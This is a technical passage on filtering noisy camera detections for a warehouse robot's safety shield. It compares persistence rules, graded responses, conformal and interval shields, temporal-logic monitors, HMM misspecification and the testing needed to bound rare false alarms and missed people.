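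If the robot speeds up again after three silent frames, it loses only about 5 cm per false detection, assuming that it accelerates as hard as it brakes. This adds up to 1% of the distance it would otherwise cover. The jerks may be a bigger problem than the lost time, since there would be almost 11,000 of them in a shift. Requiring 20 silent frames would make them less frequent, but the robot would lose about a sixth of the distance.

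To react to brief events without acting on every false detection, the automaton needs two propositions, "possible person" and "confirmed person". Only "confirmed person" should trigger the rule that requires an operator's reset. A person visible for two frames then slows the robot but still does not cause a check of the aisle.

An intermediate stage can help protect people who are visible only briefly. Suppose two detections in a row limit the robot to 1 m/s for the next ten seconds, whatever the detector reports afterwards. False alarms would trigger the limit about every two minutes and reduce the distance travelled by less than 4%. A two-frame event would trigger it about 81% of the time. In the earlier example, a worker crouched behind a pallet after two frames and stood up again a metre ahead of the robot. At 1 m/s the robot needs only about 60 cm to stop, even with the delay from the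 three-in-a-row counter, so it would not hit the worker.

*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) replaces the fixed stages with a continuous response. Its planner considers two futures, one in which a doubtful object is real and one in which it is not, and weights each by its probability. The plans for both futures begin with the same motion, and the car carries out only that shared part before planning again. If the probability that the object is real were 0.05, the car would barely slow down, while at 0.69 it would brake much more noticeably.

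Whatever the probability, the planner must keep enough room for full braking before the nearest possible position of the object. Whether it waits therefore depends on distance as well as evidence. If the detector first detects a person standing 4 metres ahead, the warehouse robot can wait 28 frames before it has to brake. If the person is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, the robot can wait only seven. Taş and Stiller note that false objects typically disappear within half a second, or ten frames. They report no experiments, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

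Industrial vehicles already adjust their response by distance. Omron describes a scanner with one safety zone and two warning zones, which can sound an alarm or control the speed. SICK has a similar warning field but says it must not be used for safety-relevant tasks, so only the inner field counts as protection. A designer who wants to include the early slowdown in a safety calculation has to make the slowdown function as reliable as the inner field.

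### Giving the shield a set of possible states

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a chosen error rate. The designer runs the model on held-out labelled examples and records the score it gave to each correct answer. For a 95% guarantee, the designer finds a cut-off that about 95% of these scores reach. At run time, the set contains every answer whose score reaches the cut-off. This set includes the correct answer at least 95% of the time, provided the new examples are exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means they come from the same mix of situations.

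Scarbro and colleagues applied this to a simulated robot following a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. They calibrated the sets on 15% of their 5,500 images. Their shield allows only actions that are safe for every state in the set.

The guarantee for the sets does not yet extend to the shield's actions, because once the shield is on, the robot visits different places and takes different images from those used for calibration. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave this to future work. Their theorem about whole runs applies only when perception is perfect. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most λ and the robot never gets stuck, a run of n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − λ)^n. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this lower bound falls to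 about 4% after 30 steps.

Rare hazards are also a problem for the warehouse robot. If a person is in the path on 1% of frames, a set that always contains only "no person" is right 99% of the time, so it meets a 95% guarantee but offers no protection. The designer has to calibrate separately on frames that contain people. But if a yes-or-no detector misses 10% of them, the set can meet a 95% guarantee on those frames only by including "person" even when the detector detects no one. The robot could then never drive fast. With a detector that gives confidence scores, the designer can include "person" for frames with fairly low scores without including it for every frame that has no detection.

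A guarantee for each frame also weakens quickly over a run. At 95% per frame, the summed error rates, which bound the chance of at least one error, reach 100% after 20 frames, or one second. Keeping that sum below 5% for an eight-hour shift would require an error rate per frame below one in 11 million, and calibrating a set to that rate takes about 11 million labelled frames. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that summing the errors can be far too cautious, and instead calibrates on whole trajectories.

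*JEPA-Shield* (2026) does the same for a vehicle with a trailer. Each calibration run contributes one score, its largest prediction error at any step, so a single guarantee covers every step of a new run up to the planning horizon. The guarantee does not cover all the plans the planner compares, and choosing the plan that looks best could favour one with an unusually large error. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies conformal sets to future human poses predicted from camera images, which is closer to the warehouse robot's task.

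### Carrying uncertainty from frame to frame

Conformal shielding evaluates each frame separately. Scarbro and Mangal's method also uses earlier frames and accounts for designers never knowing a detector's error rates exactly.

Suppose the warehouse detector fires on 900 of 1,000 labelled frames with a person and on 20 of 1,000 without one. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.88 to 0.92 for the true positive rate and 0.012 to 0.031 for the false positive rate. A firing multiplies the odds of a person by an estimated 45, but the factor could be anywhere from 29 to 75. After a period without firings, a single firing therefore puts the probability of a person between 0.03 and 0.08.

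The shield allows an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability β for every belief in this range. With β = 0.95, a shield that used the single estimate of 0.05 would narrowly allow full speed, because it would put the chance of an empty path slightly above 95%. The interval shield blocks full speed because that chance could be as low as 92%. After one frame without a detection, the highest possible probability of a person drops to about 0.01, and the robot may drive fast again. An isolated false detection therefore blocks full speed for one frame, and the shield still reacts to a real person at the first detection.

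With more states, calculating the exact range takes too long, so Scarbro and Mangal keep an upper and lower bound for each state's probability and update them by linear programming. The bounds may be wider than necessary but never too narrow. Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with one that tracks a single belief and, using a different set of perception data, with the conformal shield. The table shows the results over 200 runs each, at the setting that gave each shield its fewest failures.

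| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway (TaxiNet) | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Runway (TaxiNet) | Interval | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Grid with obstacles | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Grid with obstacles | Interval | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Runway, second data set | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Runway, second data set | Interval | 32% | 46% | 22% |

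The interval shield failed less often than the single belief on both tasks, but on the grid this was mostly because it blocked the robot. The conformal shield blocked the robot even more and finished almost no runs. When the researchers instead chose settings for the most completed runs, the single belief did best on the second data set, with 38% against 25% for the conformal shield. Stuck runs would matter less for the warehouse robot because it can always drive slowly, so a blocked command would delay its task but not end it.

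The interval method ran on models with 16 and 50 states but took too long to be practical on those with 82 and 344. A faster version that samples possible beliefs ran on all four, but it can miss the worst case, so it loses the guarantee.

Unlike the conformal shield, the interval shield has a proven guarantee for a whole run. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the smallest chance that an approved action keeps a safe system safe. In all four test models, γ was 1. With β = 0.95, the guaranteed minimum probability of staying safe was 36% for a 20-step runway task, and 66% of the test runs avoided failure. For 25 steps on the grid, the minimum was 28%, and 94% of the test runs avoided failure.

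These guarantees are true but too weak to be much use to a robot that runs 20 time steps a second. The warehouse filter's belief that a person is present never falls below about 0.0001, so a β above 0.9999 would never allow full speed. Even with β at 0.9999, the guarantee drops below 95% in less than half a minute. The intervals also don't cover bursts, since the detector fires with probability 0.8 during a false burst, far above the upper limit of 0.031.

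### Writing persistence into the rule

Filtering detections before they reach the automaton hides a safety decision in a filter setting such as K = 3. Someone who reads the rule "never move fast while a person is in the path" cannot tell that the robot ignores people who are visible for only two frames. Alternatively, the designer can send every raw detection to the automaton and state the tolerance in the rule.

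Ordinary temporal logic can express such rules, but it is awkward for camera data, where the number of objects changes from frame to frame. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for a logic that can refer to individual objects, their confidence scores and their positions in earlier or later frames. One rule checks for flicker. If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the image, the detector must have found it in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.

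A monitor like this reports that a detector is flickering, whereas a filter smooths over the flicker. In a driving simulator, the monitor took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about half a millisecond with ten. If a rule refers to later frames, the monitor also has to wait for them. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only the monitor's speed, not how many real detector failures the rules caught.

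Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, introduced an operator that counts how long a condition holds. C^τ_[a,b] φ is true at a step if φ holds on at least τ of the steps from a to b steps later. The 3-of-5 rule for the warehouse robot becomes

always (C^3_[0,4] detected → slow at step 5).

Whenever the detector fires on at least three of five frames, the robot must be slow on the next frame. To set an upper limit instead, the designer requires a minimum number of silent frames. For example, "at most two firings in five frames" becomes "at least three silent frames in five."

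The logic also gives each verdict a margin. Suppose the detector fires when its score is above 0.5, and the five scores are 0.9, 0.45, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The third-highest score is 0.6, so the condition holds with a margin of 0.1. All five scores could each change by less than 0.1 without changing the verdict. An engineer could use these margins to find cases where the rule barely triggered or barely failed to trigger.

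A monitor that reads raw detections also preserves the order of events. In the earlier gate example, separate filters reversed the order of the person's entry and the gate's closing. A rule on the raw trace can refer to the frame where the detections began, so the monitor records that the gate closed on someone. It still has to wait for enough detections before giving a verdict, and by then the gate has closed.

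Moving the count into the rule adds no evidence, so the 3-of-5 rule gives as many false alarms as before and still misses most two-frame events. Counting over a longer window doesn't help detect these events either. The detector produces about 24 false firings a minute, give or take five, so the firings from three people who each appear for two frames would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

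Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated power grid and an artificial pancreas, not on a camera. The grid tests used a standard that limits how long the voltage may be too high in any one minute. The monitor could often report a violation early, but it could confirm that a run had met the limit only near the end of the minute, because a short surge could still exceed the limit. The warehouse rule has a similar asymmetry on a much smaller scale, with either three firings or three silent frames deciding the result immediately.

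In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the step from images to propositions too brittle, so they instead apply temporal rules directly to embeddings, the numerical representations that a neural network computes from images. Their monitor agreed closely with the true verdicts on several robot manipulation tasks. Using embeddings avoids thresholding a separate detector, but it loses some transparency, which is the main reason for writing persistence into the rule.

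### Choosing between them

The table compares the designs for the rule without memory, assuming independent errors.

| Design | False alarms in an empty aisle | Added delay | Person visible for two frames | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on, slow off | Slowdown every 2.5 seconds | None | Robot reacts 99% of the time | How long misses last |
| Graded response | Slowdown every 2.5 seconds, stop every 1.8 hours | None for slowing, 130 ms for the decision to stop | Robot slows but rarely stops | Braking performance |
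| Conformal shield | Depends on the chosen confidence | None | Depends on the scores | Labelled frames from the same conditions |
| Interval shield, β = 0.95 | One-frame slowdown every 2.5 seconds | None | Robot reacts 99% of the time | Labelled frames and a model of how people move |
| 3-of-5 written into the rule | Slowdown every 19 minutes | 111 ms | Robot almost never reacts | How long flicker and real events last |

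For this robot, a graded response with an asymmetric off-delay seems the best starting point. It reacts the first time the detector fires, needs little data, and reserves the drastic response for strong evidence. The designer can still write its counts into the rule, where a reviewer can check them. Belief-based shields make more sense when single frames are ambiguous and the designer has a good model of the surroundings.

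All the designs that react to brief events also react to many false detections, and people may switch off a shield that intervenes every few seconds for no reason. SICK guards against deliberate tampering with a function that monitors a fixed outline of the surroundings and stops the machine if someone moves the scanner. People can also weaken protection without tampering, by raising the scan count. On the Keyence scanner, going from two scans to 16 adds 420 milliseconds, or 84 cm of travel at 2 m/s. Uber's designers made a similar choice when they included a one-second pause because they were worried about false alarms.

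The disruption from each intervention arguably matters more than the number of interventions. Almost 11,000 slowdowns that together reduce the robot's distance by 1% may bother people less than 180 stops that each need an operator. A graded response takes advantage of this. Making the shield harder to disable doesn't reduce the annoyance and may only encourage people to find other ways around the shield. A better detector or a second sensor reduces the false detections themselves but is more expensive.

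None of these studies measured how many needless slowdowns people will accept. A warehouse could find out by recording how often staff override the shield or change its settings during a trial. If they do so often, a somewhat slower filter that staff leave on may protect people better than a faster one they turn off.

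## What happens when the filter's assumptions are wrong for a new environment?

Suppose the company opens a second warehouse and moves the robot there. The automaton still works because the rule about people and speed is the same. But the filter may not work, because its settings suit the first warehouse's detection rates and the time people spent in the robot's path there. Dimmer lighting or a busier loading dock can change both.

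### How sensitive is the three-in-a-row rule?

The run-length formula shows the effect of changing one rate while errors stay independent. As before, a "crossing" is a person walking through the path in 14 frames.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Mean time between false alarms | Mean wait to confirm a person | Crossings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.8 hours | 186 ms | 1 in 2,300 |
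| 0.90 | 0.05 | 7 minutes | 186 ms | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 55 seconds | 186 ms | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.8 hours | 238 ms | 1 in 98 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.8 hours | 454 ms | 1 in 6 |

The false alarm rate grows roughly as the cube of the false positive rate, so five times as many false detections make false alarms 115 times as frequent. Under the rule that requires an operator to reset the system, the operator would press the button about 340 times a shift instead of four or five.

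A lower true positive rate is more dangerous, and it is harder to notice because nothing in the trace reveals the longer delays it causes. At a rate of 0.60, the robot travels 91 cm on average before the filter confirms a person, up from 37 cm. The average understates the problem, because if the designer built the shield for a confirmation delay of ten frames, 30% of people would still be unconfirmed after ten frames, compared with 0.5% in the first warehouse.

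The same sensitivity makes the false alarm rate hard to predict even in the original environment. In the earlier example of 1,000 labelled frames from an empty aisle, the 95% interval for the false positive rate ran from 0.012 to 0.031. Under the three-in-a-row rule, that range means anywhere from one false alarm every eight hours to one every 29 minutes.

The designer can compensate for one change by adjusting K. At a false positive rate of 0.10, requiring five firings in a row brings false alarms back to one every 1.5 hours but raises the mean wait to 347 ms. If the true positive rate has also fallen to 0.60, the robot has the weaker detector from the CUSUM example, and even CUSUM takes about 0.7 seconds on average, which is as long as a person needs to cross.

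Events can also become shorter while the detector stays the same. A person running across the path at 4 m/s is in it for five frames, and the rule misses one such event in eight. With a true positive rate of 0.60, it misses about three in five of these events.

### What a hidden Markov model gets wrong

An HMM with outdated rates gives confident wrong answers. If the false positive rate rises to 0.10, each firing should multiply the odds of a person by 9, but the filter still multiplies them by 45. After three firings in a row, it puts the probability of a person at 0.99, when the correct value is 0.47.

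Outdated durations can also distort the belief by changing the learned onset probability. Suppose the designer trained the HMM in an aisle where people stop to collect goods and stay for a minute on average. Someone is in the path 4.8% of the time, as in the running example, but each visit lasts 24 times as long. Visits are therefore 24 times as rare, and the learned onset probability falls from 0.001 to about 0.00004 per frame. The first firing after a quiet spell then has to overcome a much stronger belief that the path is empty.

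| Firings in a row after a quiet spell | Trained on stays of 2.5 seconds | Trained on stays of one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | above 0.999 | 0.995 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the filter trained on long stays needs four firings in a row instead of three. It would almost never confirm someone who is visible for three frames, whereas the original filter would do so 73% of the time.

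Whole-sequence decoding discounts short events even more, because a short visit requires both a rare arrival and a rare early departure. Under a model trained on long stays, four consecutive firings with silence before and after decode as four false detections, by a margin of about seven to one. An engineer using this model to analyse an incident could wrongly conclude that nobody was there.

Mathematicians have studied how far such errors can grow. González, Akyıldız and colleagues (2026), in *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification*, compare a correct filter with one that has the wrong model of how the state changes. If new observations do not push the two filters apart on average, the expected difference between their beliefs eventually stays below

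ε / (1 − C).

Here ε is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for the next step, and C is the largest fraction of an existing difference that can remain after one step. For the two models in the table, ε is about 0.019. If the detector's outputs did not bring the filters closer together, C would be 0.979 and the bound would be 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no constraint. The outputs do bring them closer, but the designer would have to prove by how much.

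Even a small average difference between the two filters would not establish safety, because they agree on most frames of an empty aisle and differ on the few frames where someone appears. The result also assumes correct detection rates, which is doubtful in a new warehouse. *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (2015) gives bounds that account for errors in the observation model, but the designer needs to know the size of those errors to use the bounds.

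### Monitors that allow for an uncertain model

Runtime monitoring researchers have developed several methods, with proofs, for estimating risk from noisy observations. The starting point is *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021). Later work includes the verified automata of van der Maas and Junges and the interval models in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026). The methods require different amounts of prior knowledge.

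| Work | What the designer must know | How uncertainty enters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junges and colleagues | The possible behaviours, and the probabilities of those that are random | Behaviour without known probabilities takes its worst case | The monitor never underestimates the risk if the model is correct |
| van der Maas and Junges | Every probability in an HMM | Only through hidden states and noisy observations | The automaton raises an alarm on every unsafe trace and on no safe one, up to a fixed length |
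| Skurka and colleagues | The states and the possible transitions | Each probability has a range, learned from recorded runs | The monitor never reports less risk than an ideal one if the true values lie within the ranges |

A Markov decision process combines random events with choices that have no assigned probability. In Junges and colleagues' main example, an aircraft is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The perception system's error rates are known, but the driver's decisions are not. The monitor computes the highest risk that any pattern of decisions could produce, given the observations so far.

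An ordinary filter does not extend easily to this setting because each possible decision leads to a different belief. The monitor has to track a set of beliefs that can double in size with every two states added to the model. Dropping small probabilities to save memory is unsafe, because a later observation may be possible only in a dropped state. The researchers therefore also developed a method that builds a copy of the model for each observation in the trace and computes the highest risk with a model checker. Its running time grows only polynomially, but it needs more memory as the trace gets longer.

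Both methods were tested on models of landing aircraft, robots with limited batteries and robots avoiding one another. Each model had 50 traces of up to 500 observations, with a limit of one second per observation. The filter easily handled one landing model with 20,910 states, but completed none of the traces on a model of similar size with a more complex sensor. It completed only one trace on a robot model with 2,161 states. The model-checking method completed nearly all of the traces on most models, averaging at most 0.14 seconds per observation. The warehouse camera delivers a frame every 0.05 seconds, so the method would be too slow for it on some of these models.

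Worst-case reasoning can also be too cautious. If the warehouse model put no limit on when people arrive, someone could always have entered on the latest frame, so no number of frames without a detection would lower the worst-case risk. The designer needs at least a range for the arrival probability.

**Verified automata.** When the HMM is fully known, a monitor can be a finite automaton that does no probability calculations at run time. In a small example by van der Maas and Junges, a car's sensor cannot distinguish an icy road from having left the road. After one "icy" reading, the probability that the car has left the road is 0.10, and after two in a row it is 0.59. For an alarm threshold of 0.25 and traces of up to three readings, an automaton that waits for two icy readings in a row before raising the alarm is provably correct. The number of readings it waits for follows from the model.

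For larger models, a learning algorithm proposes an automaton and a verifier searches for a trace that the automaton misclassifies. The algorithm uses that trace to correct the automaton and repeats the process until the verifier finds no more errors. The researchers verified automata on up to 10²² possible traces, but most of these traces had only about ten observations, or half a second of the warehouse camera's output. Longer traces take much more time to check. For the three-state car model, one check took less than a second for traces of up to 10 readings and about 21 minutes for traces of up to 25.

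The researchers also tried learning without the verifier, testing each proposed automaton on up to 100,000 sampled traces. The resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, so random testing can overlook dangerous traces even when the model is exactly right. But the verifier's proof covers only one set of probabilities, so the designer would have to repeat the process with the second warehouse's rates.

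Skurka and colleagues' method learns a range for each transition probability, so the probabilities need not be known in advance. Each range starts at almost 0 to 1 and is narrowed using recorded runs in which the true states are visible. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any HMM within the ranges would give. Rarely visited states keep wide ranges, so the monitor rates them as risky until it has more data.

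The researchers compared the interval monitor with an ordinary HMM whose probabilities were observed frequencies. On a model of one robot avoiding another, the ordinary HMM underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, usually slightly, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger on a model built to contain very unlikely sections, where the ordinary HMM rated some high-risk traces as low-risk. Brief events in a warehouse may pose the same problem if the training recordings contain few of them.

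The method took 20 milliseconds to estimate the risk for a 12-step trace, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary HMM. The run on the largest model, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours, and on a model with 10,760 states every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's. When the researchers withheld some of the state variables, the convergence proof no longer applied, and the interval monitor underestimated many risks on a board-game model.

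With enough data, the ranges converge to the true probabilities of the place the data came from, so they can be misleading elsewhere. If a range has narrowed to about 0.02 after 1,000 samples, 100 samples from a new place with a frequency of 0.10 move it only to about 0.027. A designer should probably start with wide ranges again after a move.

The interval shield has a similar limitation. Its range for the false positive rate accounts for the uncertainty of a small sample from the old warehouse, but not for a rate of 0.10 in the new one. Scarbro and Mangal note that conformal shields would also work less well if the detector's error rates changed in deployment.

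### Detecting that the model no longer fits

A separate monitor can check whether the observations still fit the model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors as gamblers betting against a model that allows a range of probabilities.

Suppose the model allows a false positive rate of up to 0.031 in an empty aisle. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on every frame. A firing multiplies the money by 3.2, and a silent frame multiplies it by 0.929. Even at a rate of 0.031, the average multiplier is just below 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain if the model is right. The chance of reaching 20 units, the alarm level, is then at most 1 in 20, however long the robot runs. If the true rate is 0.10, the money typically grows by about 5% per frame and reaches the alarm level after 60 frames,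 or three seconds.

In practice the new rate is unknown, so the researchers average 300 betting strategies. They tested this on 925 combinations of environment and model, using traces of 10,000 steps and a 5% limit on false alarms. Their monitor missed 5.0% of the traces where a monitor with access to the true probabilities raised an alarm. Two earlier types of monitor missed 15.8% and 21.5%. When the environment matched the model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case.

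A monitor can also miss a mismatch if it checks only the overall average. In one test environment, the model gave every intended move a 75% chance of success, with an allowance of 10 percentage points either way. Wind raised the chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowered it to 55% for moves to the left, so the average could still look correct. In environments of this kind, a monitor that used the agent's position detected nearly twice as many mismatches as one that did not. The warehouse robot's monitor should also use location, in case the detector does better in one aisle than in another.

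A fall in the true positive rate is harder to detect. The monitor might detect more gaps within runs of firings, but it won't detect a person whom the detector misses in every frame. Finding those misses requires a test with people whose positions are known.

### A test that would reveal a bad filter

Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to show that a filter is slow. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) found that most of the video detection methods they tested greatly increased detection delay but barely changed average precision, the standard score.

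Recall per frame has the same weakness. It is the share of frames containing a person on which the filter reports one. Suppose a test contains 90 people who each stand in the path for ten seconds and ten who are each there for two frames. A filter that switches on after three firings and off after five frames without a firing reports a person on about 98.5% of the relevant frames but misses nearly all ten brief visits. Catching all ten would raise recall by only 0.1 percentage points.

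A better test uses staged events with known start and end times, such as a dummy moving on a rail, and scores each event once. The table shows the warehouse filter's expected performance with its original detector and with a lower true positive rate. In the order test, a gate closes one second after a person enters, and the filters require five firings for the person and two for the gate.

| Measurement | True positive rate 0.90 | True positive rate 0.60 |
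|---|---|---|
| Three-frame events confirmed | 73% | 22% |
| Five-frame events confirmed | 87.5% | 39% |
| 14-frame events confirmed | 99.96% | 83% |
| Median confirmation delay | 3 frames | 7 frames |
| Delay exceeded by 1% of people | 9 frames | 34 frames |
| Gate closing read before the person's entry | 0.4% | 48% |

Comparing recall across event durations can help identify why the filter is missing events. If recall is as expected for short events but the filter misses one in 60 of the 14-frame events, the detector's misses probably persist from frame to frame. If recall is lower than expected at every duration, the detector's true positive rate has probably fallen.

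*CaTDet* (2018) measures delay from an object's first frame to its first detection, and compares detectors at equal precision because a detector could otherwise shorten its delay by firing more often. A filter test should measure confirmation delay similarly, from a person's first frame to the first confirmed report, and compare filters at an equal false alarm rate. It should report the whole distribution of delays and count people the filter never confirms as exceeding every delay limit.

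**Order errors.** The tester should vary the gap between two events and record how often the automaton reads them in the wrong order.

Measuring false alarms per hour requires an aisle that is known to be empty, but no frame-by-frame labels. Ten minutes of recording contains 12,000 frames, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.02 to within about 0.0025 if errors are independent. A rise to 0.10 would therefore show up quickly. Ten minutes would not be enough to show that the complete filter rarely gives false alarms, because rare bursts of errors may not occur in that time.

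Showing that directly takes much longer. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so

T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

For a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the robot needs to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, which is 125 days of continuous operation or 375 eight-hour shifts. The requirement rises to about 4,700 hours if one false alarm occurs and about 6,300 if two occur.

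A filter that meets the limit can still fail a 3,000-hour test that allows no false alarms. With the original detector and independent errors, requiring five firings in a row would give an average of one false alarm in about 4,400 hours. That filter would have only about a 50% chance of passing. To pass 90% of the time, a filter would need a true rate of about one false alarm per 30,000 hours.

Ten robots could collect the data in 300 hours each, but only if they work in conditions that represent the new warehouse. For example, data from an aisle without a coat on a hook provides no evidence about the aisle that has one. Engineers can also record the 216 million frames once and replay them through different filters.

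Similarly, to show that the filter misses a person in fewer than one in 1,000 crossings, a tester needs about 3,000 crossings without a miss. The original filter misses one in 2,300, so it meets the requirement but would pass this test only about 27% of the time.

Replayed recordings cannot test the shield, because its decisions change what the camera captures next. The final test has to run the complete system, with dummies or in simulation, and count violations from the true positions of people, not from the automaton's trace. It should also record resets and time spent driving slowly.

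Most random trials would cover easy cases. Skurka and colleagues collected extra training data where their risk estimates were most uncertain. On one model, this matched the accuracy of unguided sampling after exploring about two thirds as many states, but on another it made little difference. In the warehouse, a tester could similarly concentrate on short visits, dark aisles and people partly hidden by pallets. The tester would find faults faster this way, but to estimate how often they would occur in normal work, the tester has to weight each result by how common its conditions are.
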